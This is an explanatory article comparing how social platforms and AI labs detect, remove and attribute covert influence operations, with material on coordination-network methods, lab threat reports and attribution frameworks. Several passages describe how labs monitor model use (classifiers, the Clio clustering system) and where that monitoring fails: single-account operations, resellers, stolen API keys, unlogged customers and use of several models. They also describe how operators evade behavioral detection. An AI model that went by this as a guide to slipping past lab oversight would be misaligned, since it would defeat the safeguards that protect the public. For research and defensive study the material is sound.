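# What AI model providers can learn from a decade of social platform action against covert influence operations

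## How platforms came to police influence operations, and how AI labs followed

A covert influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments run them, and so do domestic political groups and firms that sell the service to clients. Such operations are ancient, but social media made them cheaper, because a small staff can pose as hundreds of ordinary citizens who happen to agree. Since 2017, the companies that own social media and video services, usually called platforms, have looked for these operations, removed their accounts in batches and told the public what they found. Since 2024, AI labs, the companies that train AI models and offer them to users, have done much the same to people who use a model to write an operation's posts, create its fake personas or plan its campaign.

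Much of the vocabulary for describing influence operations comes from Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta. In July 2018 Facebook began using the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior", or CIB. Nathaniel Gleicher (2018), its head of cybersecurity policy, defined CIB in *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns* as people or organizations working together to create networks of accounts and Pages that mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. The phrase has since spread well beyond Facebook, and Goldstein (2024), in *Old Meets New in Online Influence*, treats it as Meta's name for what much of the field calls influence operations. But CIB requires fake accounts at the center, so a covert influence operation that worked only through a bogus think tank and some paid writers would fall outside Facebook's term.

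### Actors, behavior and content

A company can act against a campaign because of who runs it, how it operates or what it publishes. François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, gave this distinction its usual form, the "ABC" of disinformation. In one of her examples, which has all three elements, a set of Twitter accounts spread news in September 2014 of toxic fumes from a chemical accident in Louisiana. The content was a hoax. The behavior was deceptive because the accounts worked together to imitate a spontaneous local panic. The actor was the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organization in Saint Petersburg, though platforms and the US government took some years to confirm that.

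François observed that public debate in the United States focused mostly on actors and that governments worried most about content, while technology companies had settled on behavior. The companies had practical reasons for this choice. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) explains that most of what these campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political speech if it came from real supporters. Real people also unknowingly share posts written by trolls, so the text of a post is a poor guide to who is part of an operation. Coordination alone is also a poor guide because political campaigns routinely organize their supporters' posting, as the researcher Shannon McGregor points out in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*. Facebook's definition therefore depends mostly on the use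 of fake accounts.

Facebook still considered who was behind an operation, however. In April 2018, three months before it introduced CIB, it removed a group of Pages and accounts solely because the IRA controlled them. Gleicher's 2019 policy used behavior to decide whether to act, but it reserved the broadest penalties for foreign actors and for governments. In those cases, Facebook would also remove every other property on its services that belonged to the people and organizations responsible.

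### From the 2016 election to regular reporting

Platforms had always fought spam, which is also deceptive, but they had overlooked political deception. Before the 2016 US presidential election, platforms generally had no clear policies against influence operations and no teams formally in charge of preventing them, according to *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021). Security staff were watching for hacking and malware, but a Russian employee could pose as an American activist without using either.

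The IRA employed such people. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media* (2019) describes it as Kremlin-backed, and the committee concluded that it had sought to harm Hillary Clinton's chances in 2016 and support Donald Trump. Most of its output was less direct, aggravating existing disputes over race, immigration and gun rights. The IRA targeted African Americans more than any other group. Its staff also persuaded real Americans to sign petitions and help organize rallies.

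Facebook first addressed influence operations at length in April 2017, in *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017). The paper announced that the company's security team would expand its work beyond hacking, malware and scams to include attempts to manipulate civic debate. It reported that people, not bots, ran most of the fake accounts involved, and that Facebook detected these accounts by their behavior without assessing what they posted. Facebook could not say definitively who was responsible, but its data did "not contradict" the US intelligence conclusion that Russia was. The paper estimated that content from the operations Facebook knew about accounted for less than 0.1% of the total reach of civic content on the platform in the last months of 2016.

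In September, Facebook's chief security officer, Alex Stamos (2017), gave more specific figures. Some 470 inauthentic accounts and Pages, likely operated out of Russia, had spent about $100,000 on roughly 3,000 ads. Researchers working for the Senate later estimated that IRA content on Facebook had reached 126 million people, Courthouse News reported. This is consistent with the white paper, because a very small share of all the political material on Facebook can still reach a great many people.

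The other companies disclosed their findings piecemeal, depending on what each could see and was willing to admit. Two weeks after Stamos's post, Twitter announced that 22 of the roughly 450 accounts Facebook had shared with it matched accounts on its own platform. Google published its findings at the end of October 2017, a day before a congressional hearing. Reddit and Tumblr waited until March 2018, after the US Department of Justice had indicted the IRA. Twitter also notified about 1.4 million people that they might have engaged with IRA accounts, but the major platforms soon stopped sending such notices.

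François and douek stress how much of this depended on political pressure in Washington, and the French case supports them. An operation of Russian origin targeted France's 2017 election with very similar methods, but French lawmakers made no comparable effort to uncover it, and by 2021 no platform had published detailed information about it.

The Senate committee found that the IRA's activity rose after the election, by 59 percent on Facebook and 238 percent on Instagram, so a single clean-up would not be enough. The platforms' improvised disclosures became routine. Twitter opened a public archive of accounts and posts from state-linked operations in October 2018, Reddit began quarterly security reports a year later, and in the spring of 2020 Facebook moved to monthly reports and Google to a quarterly bulletin. By the end of August 2021, Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65, Twitter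 38 and Reddit 3. These figures partly reflect what each company chose to count as an operation. By then, the companies were already investing less in reporting.

### The labs take up the practice

The first threat report from an AI lab was about hackers. In February 2024, OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) alongside Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*. The two reports described how known groups, such as the Russian-linked Forest Blizzard, had used language models. OpenAI judged that its models gave these groups only limited help.

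In May, OpenAI published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), which covers five operations: two from Russia, one each from China and Iran, and one run by a commercial company in Israel. The operators had used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, translate text, make up names and biographies for fake accounts, and debug code. Researchers and platforms had already tracked several of the operations, including the Russian one called Doppelganger and the Chinese one called Spamouflage. OpenAI acknowledged that its investigations were possible partly because others had published so much about such networks over the years.

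The practice also reached AI labs through people who had worked at platforms. Ben Nimmo, now principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, was the first head of investigations at the analysis firm Graphika, and then led threat intelligence at Meta. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a recorded conversation with the journalist Jim Sciutto, he recalls discovering and naming Spamouflage in 2019 and later being at Meta when it removed a large part of the network. OpenAI's reports rate operations on the Breakout Scale, Nimmo's six-category measure of how far content spreads beyond an operation's own accounts. None of the five operations in the May 2024 report scored above two.

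By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, including scam and hacking networks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published threat reports in March, August and November of that year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm, including influence operations. Google and Microsoft report as both platforms and AI providers. Google removes influence operations from YouTube and publishes on the misuse of its AI models. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, tracks state-backed groups across the internet and sells access to AI models. Either company could in principle follow an operation from the first prompt to the published post, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can do by itself.

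### What each company can see

A platform encounters an operation once its accounts are active. It can see how the accounts behave together, such as when several post the same text in quick succession, and it holds records that outsiders cannot collect. When Stamos's team searched for Russian ad buyers in 2017, it could look for accounts with US internet addresses whose language was set to Russian. The platform can also see who follows the accounts, who replies and how far a post travels. It sees little of the planning behind the operation, such as how targets were chosen and work was assigned.

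AI labs sometimes see the internal work behind influence operations. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes the company's view as covering an intermediate phase, after operators have acquired internet access, email addresses and social media accounts but before they distribute finished posts or malware. Users in this phase give the model drafts, plans and sometimes paperwork. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to polish the internal work reports of a network that posted criticism of the United States.

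OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other documents from this user described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics of the Chinese government. The Takaichi campaign left few public traces by comparison. Its YouTube videos had single-digit view counts, and a platform analyst who found them would have had little reason to suspect an organization of that size. The figures come from the user's own reports, however, and people reporting to their superiors have some reason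 to exaggerate. OpenAI found public activity that matched some of the claims, but not all.

Once the text leaves the chat window, the lab is in much the same position as any outside researcher. OpenAI conceded in May 2024 that it does not always know how people distribute what its models generate. In one Russian case from the February 2026 report, a user generated seven short posts with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X under six different accounts. One post had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827. The accounts' existing audiences probably explain the difference, and a lab has no direct view of those. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposed adding distribution to the framework's actors, behavior and content, and distribution is the element that labs are worst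 placed to assess.

A lab may also see only a small part of the content an operation produces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake institute with its own website, list of experts and index of national "sovereignty". The operation used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute, but the articles on the site came from elsewhere. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of other people's work.

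The platforms' behavior test is harder for AI labs to apply. On Facebook a fake account is itself the violation, but a ChatGPT account has no public to deceive. A request for ten comments about an election may come from a propagandist, a campaign volunteer or a student. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translations and code edits, that can be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Investigators therefore have to find the deception in the prompts or match the output to fake accounts elsewhere. The users behind the fake institute, for example, told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. Either way, investigators have to read content much more closely than the platforms' test would suggest. OpenAI's 2024 reports accordingly adapted François's framework to actor, behavior and "completions", meaning a model's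 responses to prompts.

Labs also differ from platforms in how they sell their product. Platforms have paying customers too, and the IRA was one, but an advertiser's message appears on the platform. Many of a lab's customers connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API), and the people who converse with that software may have no account with the lab. One scam network that OpenAI banned in early 2026 combined ordinary ChatGPT accounts with an API customer and used a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist to draw in Indonesian men. Customers can also be victims, as when Anthropic found attackers who had stolen a company's API key, the credential that identifies a paying customer, and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

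Facebook's term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" refers to several accounts acting together. An AI lab cannot count on finding such a network, because one person with a capable model may need only one account. Anthropic describes individuals who sustained hacking campaigns against many victims at once, which a year earlier would have required several skilled operators.

Finally, some misuse needs no audience. Platforms and researchers can catch propaganda that a lab has missed, because it has to appear in public to have any effect, but they get no such chance with espionage. A group that Anthropic connects with Russian intelligence gathering used Claude in operations against more than 20 organizations and took over 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency. Planning documents are even harder to follow up. Nimmo describes a user, probably working for a Chinese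 government entity, who had ChatGPT draft a proposal for a system to monitor the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. OpenAI has no evidence of whether anyone built it.

Despite these differences, investigators at both kinds of company follow much the same steps. They find the accounts behind an operation and decide, with varying confidence, who is responsible. They remove the accounts and watch for the operators' return. Then they choose what to publish, try to find out whether the enforcement made any difference, and pass leads to other companies, researchers and governments. Throughout, their employers must deal with users who believe they were banned by mistake, researchers who want the data and, increasingly, the law.

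## Finding the accounts behind an operation

Platforms keep the details of their detection systems secret because operators would use those details to stay hidden, but the cases they publish follow a common sequence. An investigation starts from a few suspect accounts, called the seed. Investigators look for other accounts connected to the seed, work out by hand which of them belong to the operation, and then remove the whole group at once. AI labs have borrowed this sequence, though it suits their products less well.

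### From a seed to a network

An investigation can start with a tip from outside the company, a user's complaint or an automated flag. Twitter, for example, used Facebook's 2017 list of suspected Russian accounts as a starting point. Platforms can also draw on past cases. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes automated systems that are tuned to the habits of the Russian operation Doppelganger and typically block its ads before anyone sees them.

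Investigators then expand the seed by looking for other accounts that share something with the accounts in it. Someone who runs fifty accounts needs devices, internet addresses, material to post and a way to pay for any ads, and it is hard to keep these separate for every account. One network in Meta's report operated from France and Spain and targeted audiences in France and seven African countries. Fake profiles, some apparently bought from account farms, managed its Pages and placed its ads, and it used the same ad images as other known Russian operations at the same time. Another network sent readers to its websites through complex redirects, as Doppelganger had done in earlier years.

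Most of these links prove little on their own. Families share computers, a whole university can share an internet address, and a marketing freelancer may manage pages for a dozen clients, so people have to look at the accounts before the company acts. In the French and Spanish case, Meta found links to freelancers who were probably working for Russian individuals.

Finally, the platform decides what to do about the network as a whole. Meta's policy targets deceptive behavior, so the company removes a fake profile with the rest of the network even if that profile has posted nothing objectionable. Removing all the accounts at once also gives the operators less warning. Meta removed 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages and 13 Instagram accounts over an operation aimed at Armenia's June 2026 election.

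Links can expose accounts even before they do anything. In its work against fraud, Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan that it believes were mass-produced and stored for later use. Dormant accounts have no posts for a content filter to check. Meta says coordination patterns, structural anomalies or intelligence from partners revealed such operations.

### Rare targets and false alarms

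Looking for links also makes up for the unreliability of the first flag. Covert operators are very rare among a platform's users, so even a good detector will flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to influence operations, and its detector catches 90% of the bad accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the good ones. It would flag 900 accounts correctly and 9,999 wrongly. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are truly violating, would be only about 8%.

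Now suppose the platform acts on a flagged account only if it is linked to another flagged account, such as by a shared device. If 80% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones are linked this way, 720 operators and about 100 innocent users remain. Precision rises to 88%, and a team of investigators can check 820 accounts by hand.

| Rule | Operators flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision | Recall |
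|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% | 90% |
| Flag plus link, if 1% of false flags have one | 720 | about 100 | 88% | 72% |
| Flag plus link, if 10% of false flags have one | 720 | about 1,000 | 42% | 72% |

The last row shows how much the result depends on innocent accounts having few links to each other. Members of a political movement share slogans, articles and sometimes an office computer, so if the detector tends to flag activists, the link requirement will clear fewer of them.

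Recall, the share of violating accounts that the platform flags, falls from 90% to 72%. The 180 operators who drop out at the second stage will tend to be the ones who kept their accounts carefully apart or had only one.

### Comparing accounts by what they share

Outside researchers cannot see devices or payments, so they have developed a method that relies on public behavior. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes its general form. Researchers start with behavior that independent people would rarely have in common, such as posting the same set of links, reposting the same set of posts or using the same hashtags in the same order. They record which accounts used which items, calculate how much each pair of accounts overlaps, and connect the pair, using that number as the strength of the connection. They then discard the weak connections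 and see which accounts are still joined.

One common measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of items two accounts have in common divided by the number of different items they used between them. Suppose one account shared the links {a, b, c, d} and another shared {b, c, d, e}. They have three links in common out of five, so their similarity is 3/5. A third account that shared {d, f, g, h} has one link in common with the first out of seven, so their similarity is 1/7. A cutoff of one half would connect the first two accounts and leave the third unconnected.

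Popular items distort this measure. If d is a story that half the country shared, sharing it is almost no evidence of coordination, and removing it lowers the two similarities to 2/4 and zero. Researchers usually keep such items but give rarer ones more weight. They also leave out accounts with few posts, because two people who have each shared only one link can match perfectly by chance.

When Pacheco and colleagues applied the method to images about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they excluded accounts that had posted fewer than five images and kept the strongest 1% of connections. This left 315 accounts in three groups, two opposing the protests and one supporting them. The researchers also looked for identical hashtag sequences in tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all of which had posted through "Backfire Trump", an app that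 tweeted at President Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. Some or all of these accounts may have belonged to real campaigners who had let the app post for them.

The method can therefore find people who act together, but it can't show whether they are lying about who they are. Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in telling authentic from inauthentic coordination. Because Facebook's policy depends on that distinction, a similarity network is a poor basis for banning anyone, though it is useful for expanding a seed.

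### How accurate the method is

Accuracy was hard to measure until Twitter published data on the operations it had removed. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) tested whether the method could distinguish accounts in operations from six countries from ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. Their score, AUC, is the chance that a method ranks a random operation account above a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The usual approach, which keeps only very similar pairs of accounts, scored 0.47 to 0.61 with the settings from earlier studies, depending on the trace, and 0.52 to 0.72 with the best settings.

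The researchers got better results by looking for accounts that resemble many others, even weakly, than by looking for accounts that closely resemble one. Merging five kinds of trace, including shared links, into a single network also helped, because different operations leave different traces. The network of shared links alone included 94% of the Russian accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones. The merged network had an average AUC of 0.83. A classifier trained on Twitter's labels did best, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70 on data pooled from all the countries.

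Precision would be lower on a whole platform. About one in 17 accounts in the Luceri data belonged to an operation, compared with one in 10,000 in the invented example above. If the test accounts had the same mix as the full dataset, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.2% of ordinary users. On a platform with 10 million accounts, it would then flag more than 20,000 innocent people along with 700 operators.

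Newer tests estimate how much similarity between accounts would arise by chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) compares each pair of accounts with simulated pairs that are just as active but pick their items at random, in proportion to each item's popularity. Very active accounts look alike even when their choices are random. Among equally active pairs, the typical chance similarity in hashtags rose from about 0.2 for accounts with ten uses to more than 0.9 for accounts with 500. Two pairs in the Cuban data had almost the same similarity, about 0.74. Chance would produce similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, while the more active pair was less similar than chance would predict.

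Across nine operations, the best version of this method had a mean AUC of about 0.75, but results varied widely. It distinguished a Venezuelan operation's accounts from others almost perfectly, but scored 0.34 on an Iranian operation, which is worse than guessing. Silva and colleagues could test only fairly active accounts. In another Iranian operation, only 227 of the 2,519 known accounts were active enough.

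Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, ran a similar test on 26 operations. Their method matched the known accounts better than any of 20 earlier methods, although they had told it how many accounts to look for. They also found unusually dense groups in nearly every dataset, whether or not those groups were the operation. When they combined all the traces, the groups were mostly ordinary users, with median precision of 4% to 22% depending on how they modeled chance. A tight cluster in a network diagram is therefore not evidence of coordination by itself. As Iannucci and colleagues note, earlier studies had suggested that different states' operations were working together, but Pantè and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, found no statistical evidence of this once they included ordinary users for comparison.

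Small operations also have to be far more blatant than large ones before an analysis of timing can find them. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair of accounts a score that averages zero if the two act independently and rises as their timing becomes harder to explain by chance. One standard test can find a group of k accounts among n if the average score within the group is greater than √n/(k−1). Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs an average score of 1, at which a typical pair's timing would occur by chance roughly one time in seven. A group of 11 needs a score of 10, at which the timing would occur by chance about one time in 60,000.

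Researchers who cannot check their results usually set strict criteria. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) merges five traces, discards groups of fewer than six accounts and identifies 542 accounts in 11 groups, about 1% of the users who had shown any similarity. This probably spares most innocent users, but it makes small operations even harder to find.

### Behavioral detection and generative AI

All these methods rely on operators repeating themselves, which generative AI makes easier to avoid. Pacheco and colleagues foresaw in 2020 that operators would use language models to paraphrase their posts, and partly for that reason compared hashtags instead of wording.

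Every influence network in Meta's August 2026 report used generative AI. Some had AI-made profile photos, while others automated the production of text, images and video. Meta still concluded that "behavioral detection approaches remain effective", because it had identified these networks through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis.

An operation can use an AI model to write a thousand different comments, but it still has to get phones and payment cards elsewhere. Meta describes a commercial operation based in Israel that used AI to write comments suited to each post, which left few clues in the text. The operation still needed 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts to publish its material, and Meta found them.

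However, Meta's evidence shows only that using AI does not make a network undetectable, because its sample contains only networks it detected. Meta could have drawn the same conclusion from these ten cases whether it had caught ten networks out of eleven or ten out of a hundred. The fact that all ten used AI is also weak evidence about detection. It mostly suggests that few operators now work without AI, since otherwise Meta would have caught some of them too.

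Operations that outsiders discover independently would be a better test. Meta credits GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, with first exposing a fake research institute that a network on Meta's platforms used to run opinion polls in Moldova. Systematically counting such cases and checking which ones Meta already knew about would give some indication of the networks it misses.

The academic data may have the same bias, because the labels come from a platform's own takedowns. Iannucci and colleagues found that their crudest models of chance, which ignore people's daily routines, picked out the labeled accounts best. This may mean that the accounts made little effort to imitate normal posting times and that better-hidden operations never entered the data. The result could also come from how the researchers who built the datasets chose the ordinary users.

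Operators try to defeat behavioral signals. OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes a Chinese team that had studied Facebook closely and planned to keep its accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not detect coordination. AI can help operators avoid detection. Anthropic banned an account that had used Claude to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, and linked the operation to a technology company in Istanbul. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, kept each one looking normal for a while before using it, and regularly renewed its cookies and internet address. Meta was right to add that defenders' current advantage is unlikely to last indefinitely.

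### How labs look for misuse

AI labs begin with the text of conversations. They run classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on users' prompts and the model's answers. Meta, both a lab and a platform, uses them on its Meta AI assistant to block or flag harmful material. Some classifiers look for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

The base-rate problem also applies here. Meta analyzed about a month of prompts that its classifier for cyber misuse had flagged. Nearly 92% involved developing exploits, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, while only 1% involved evading security software. Meta takes this as a sign that most of these users are in the early stages of preparing attacks. But students and professional security testers write exploits too, and they probably far outnumber criminals. Without knowing the classifier's precision, readers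 cannot tell how many of the flagged users were a threat. Meta does say that it allows educational and defensive uses and may act when someone is particularly persistent.

Requests from influence operations are even harder to recognize one at a time, so labs also compare requests and accounts. Operators who automate their work tend to leave a distinctive pattern. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, a person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to generate fake news supporting the Awami League, a party then out of power. A program called "fake_news_3.py" made the requests, always for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. This fixed format is the equivalent of a shared hashtag sequence, and Anthropic has built detection based on it. In other operations, people pasted nearly identical pages of instructions into hundreds of sessions.

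A lab also needs a way to find patterns it has not thought to look for, preferably without employees reading private conversations at random. In December 2024 Anthropic introduced a system for this called Clio, described by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues in a paper of the same name. Clio uses Claude to write a short description of each conversation that leaves out personal details. It groups similar descriptions, has Claude write a title and summary for each group, and drops groups that involve too few users. Analysts can then browse the remaining groups. In September 2024 this had already led Anthropic to a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce spam for search engines. The pattern across the accounts broke the rules, although no single conversation did.

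Anthropic extended this approach in 2025 with hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries. It developed the technique for versions of Claude that can operate a computer, where one click looks harmless but thousands may belong to a click farm. Its investigators used Clio and hierarchical summarization, along with classifiers, for the cases in the company's March 2025 threat report. Clio's privacy protections limit its use for this kind of work, however, because a rule that hides groups with very few users will also tend to hide an operation with one account.

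When a classifier, a cluster or an outside tip points to an account, investigators read its activity and search for traces of it elsewhere. The most direct check is to look for the model's output in public. Anthropic found a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched text from Claude exactly. Such a match links a private account to a public one with much more certainty than two similar posts on X could, because the lab has a record of the text being written. Any editing makes the match weaker evidence. A story one Russian user produced with Claude appeared word for word in a single Telegram post, while the RIA Novosti news agency carried variations of the headline. In the Bangladeshi case, the text was made into videos. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but could not identify all the channels that carried the output.

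Once a lab has identified some public accounts, it can find related ones much as a platform or an academic would. OpenAI linked a group of ChatGPT users in China to X accounts that had posted their comments and cartoons. It then noticed a second group of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed their data. None of these appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they reposted the first group's material, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. Most of this evidence was public, though only OpenAI could have connected the first group to the ChatGPT users.

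### One Claude account and 70 news sites

An operation that Anthropic calls GTG-54002 is the fullest example of how the two kinds of evidence fit together. It used a single Claude account to write and rewrite articles for about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the articles and spread them. Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed mainly at readers in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC).

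The agency used Claude to write original articles and to give real journalists' work a political slant. It sometimes turned one story into two versions with opposite slants for different audiences, or added politics to a story that had none. It also moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. The articles carried the bylines of invented reporters. In every prompt, the agency asked for the same data format, an exact length, and three or four links to other articles on the same site. The links helped the sites rise in search rankings.

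Anthropic found the account while investigating influence operations. Much of the evidence connecting the websites to the account came from outside Claude. Someone in France had registered all the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025, and the sites ran on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment. Most of the commenting accounts were created in June and July of that year, and many had AI-generated profile photos. On September 11, 2025, the seventy sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adapted to each site's region, which independent newsrooms would not do.

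The network had no consistent ideology, which fits a company that sells influence to different clients. Anthropic suspects that at least one client had a stake in the conflict between the DRC and Rwanda. Most of the network's 318 articles on the DRC favored the Congolese government, and its early followers on X were mostly fake personas tied to the country. But those articles made up less than 4% of the total, and Anthropic could not confirm who had paid for any of it. It found no evidence that a government directed the network.

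Anthropic says it disrupted the operation early, before it could build a real audience, and most of the articles it identified drew little visible engagement. But the report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onward, so the sites had been running for at least two and a half months by then, and the thousands of articles were already online.

### Where network signals fail for labs

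X had more than 300 accounts to compare in this case, and Anthropic had one. The methods that platforms rely on compare accounts, so they fail when an operation uses only one. The Malaysian platform also ran from a single Claude account. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, will probably make single-account operations more common, because one person can direct many agents at once. A lab can still notice the volume and regularity of the requests, but a legitimate publisher or marketing firm may also produce articles in bulk, so the lab has to judge what the text is for.

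When access is resold, an account may not correspond to one user. A reseller may send many unrelated customers' requests through one account, mixing a propagandist's work with other people's homework and computer code, or spread one customer's requests over several accounts. Some resellers also defraud their customers. Anthropic found a group that advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Anyone using those details would look like the customer.

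Stolen API keys have a similar effect. The criminals mentioned earlier used a company's key to attack a French retail chain and probe an online identity service. The account's payment details and history were the victim's, so they would not have looked suspicious. To catch this, a lab has to notice a change in how an account is used. If it then just bans the account, it punishes the victim.

Labs also agree not to keep some customers' conversations. When Anthropic introduced Clio, it excluded some trusted organizations with such agreements from the analysis. A classifier can still check these customers' requests as they arrive, but without stored text, a lab cannot compare last month's prompts or establish whether a suspicious post on X came from its model.

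Even complete records would cover only one company's models. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly seeing operators use several models. In one example it gave, a probable Russian operation had ChatGPT write prompts for what appeared to be another company's video generator. The Chinese law enforcement user who tried to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister also described using locally deployed models, whose activity no lab can monitor. In the Bangladeshi case, Claude could not generate images, so the 15 image prompts in each batch probably went to another company's model, where they may have looked like ordinary requests for pictures.

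## Deciding who is responsible

A company can find a network of accounts without knowing who is behind it. A full attribution combines four claims: the accounts are connected, people in a particular place run them, those people work for a particular organization, and that organization is acting for a particular client or state. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, Anthropic could link the 70 fake local news sites to one another and to an agency in France, but it could not confirm who had paid for the articles.

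Uncertainty builds up along this chain. Suppose investigators are 95% sure that a set of accounts is connected. If it is, they are 90% sure that people in Russia run it. If so, they are 80% sure that a certain company employs those people, and if that is also true, 60% sure that the company is working for the government. The chance that all four claims are true is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 41%, so a report that asserted all of them would more likely be wrong than right, even though each step looked probable.

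A company can remove the accounts without settling all of this. But the later claims affect how severely a platform punishes the operators, whether a government can justify sanctions, and whether Twitter would add the operation to its public archive.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

On July 31, 2018, Facebook removed 32 Pages and accounts and declined to name anyone as responsible. Explaining why in a post from Facebook (2018), Alex Stamos distinguished the group that carries out an operation from the sponsor behind it. Even the group can be hard to identify. The owner of the internet address used to register a fake account may have nothing to do with the operation, because operators rent commercial servers and take over innocent people's computers.

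Stamos sorted the evidence into four kinds: political motive, coordination, techniques and technical forensics. To judge political motive, investigators compare an operation's apparent goals with a government's known goals. Stamos thought companies should not comment publicly on motive, because they lack the human sources and intercepted communications that intelligence agencies have.

The strength of evidence for coordination between two groups depends on what they share. A group that holds stolen documents before anyone has published them has probably dealt with the thieves. Two groups that repost each other in public may never have been in contact.

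An operation's techniques may resemble those of a known group. Facebook would describe such resemblances but would not name anyone on that basis alone. Technical evidence, such as traces of shared software or servers, can point to a specific group or location. Facebook would name an actor when it had high confidence in this evidence, especially if a partner's independent findings agreed.

The evidence suggested that the Internet Research Agency (IRA) ran the 32 Pages and accounts, but did not establish it. A known IRA account had administered one of the Pages, but genuine political groups had interacted with IRA content before. The techniques resembled the IRA's, but Facebook and others had described those techniques in public, so anyone could have copied them. The technical traces were too weak for high confidence. Facebook gave them to US law enforcement and told the public that the operators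 might be the IRA with better security or might be a separate group. The episode also suggests that threat reports can make later attribution harder, because the more detail they give about a group's methods, the less a resemblance to that group proves.

Influence operations also leave less technical evidence than hacking does. In First Draft's *Facebook’s ex-security chief on disinformation campaigns*, Stamos points out that there is no malware to analyze, because the operators use the platform as its designers intended. The companies hold almost all the technical data.

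### Frameworks and confidence levels

Researchers have since tried to make attribution more consistent. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022), a report for two European centers that study strategic communication and hybrid threats, sets out a widely used framework. It distinguishes technical evidence, such as who owns a web domain, from behavioral evidence about how accounts act and contextual evidence about content, politics and who benefits. Investigators using it also record whether each item comes from open sources, a company's private data or classified intelligence, and they consider the legal and ethical consequences of naming someone.

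Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) adopts most of this framework but leaves out classified sources. According to Palmertz (2025), in *Attribution of Information Influence Operations*, it has also influenced the threat intelligence firm Recorded Future and the European Union's diplomatic service.

Unlike Stamos, these frameworks include political context as evidence. But Pamment and Smith warn that asking who benefits can mislead investigators, because an operator can design a campaign to look like someone else's. Microsoft also warns about these "false flag" operations and adds that several countries often have similar priorities.

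The EU's Exposure Matrix allows for cases in which investigators have little evidence beyond context. According to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project, three of its categories cover official, state-controlled and state-linked channels, all of which investigators can attribute to a state. The fourth covers channels that behave similarly and consistently side with the state, but that investigators cannot necessarily attribute to it. Even the EU does not routinely attribute incidents. Its 2026 threat report attributed 29% of documented incidents to Russia and 6% to China, according to the Social Science Research Council.

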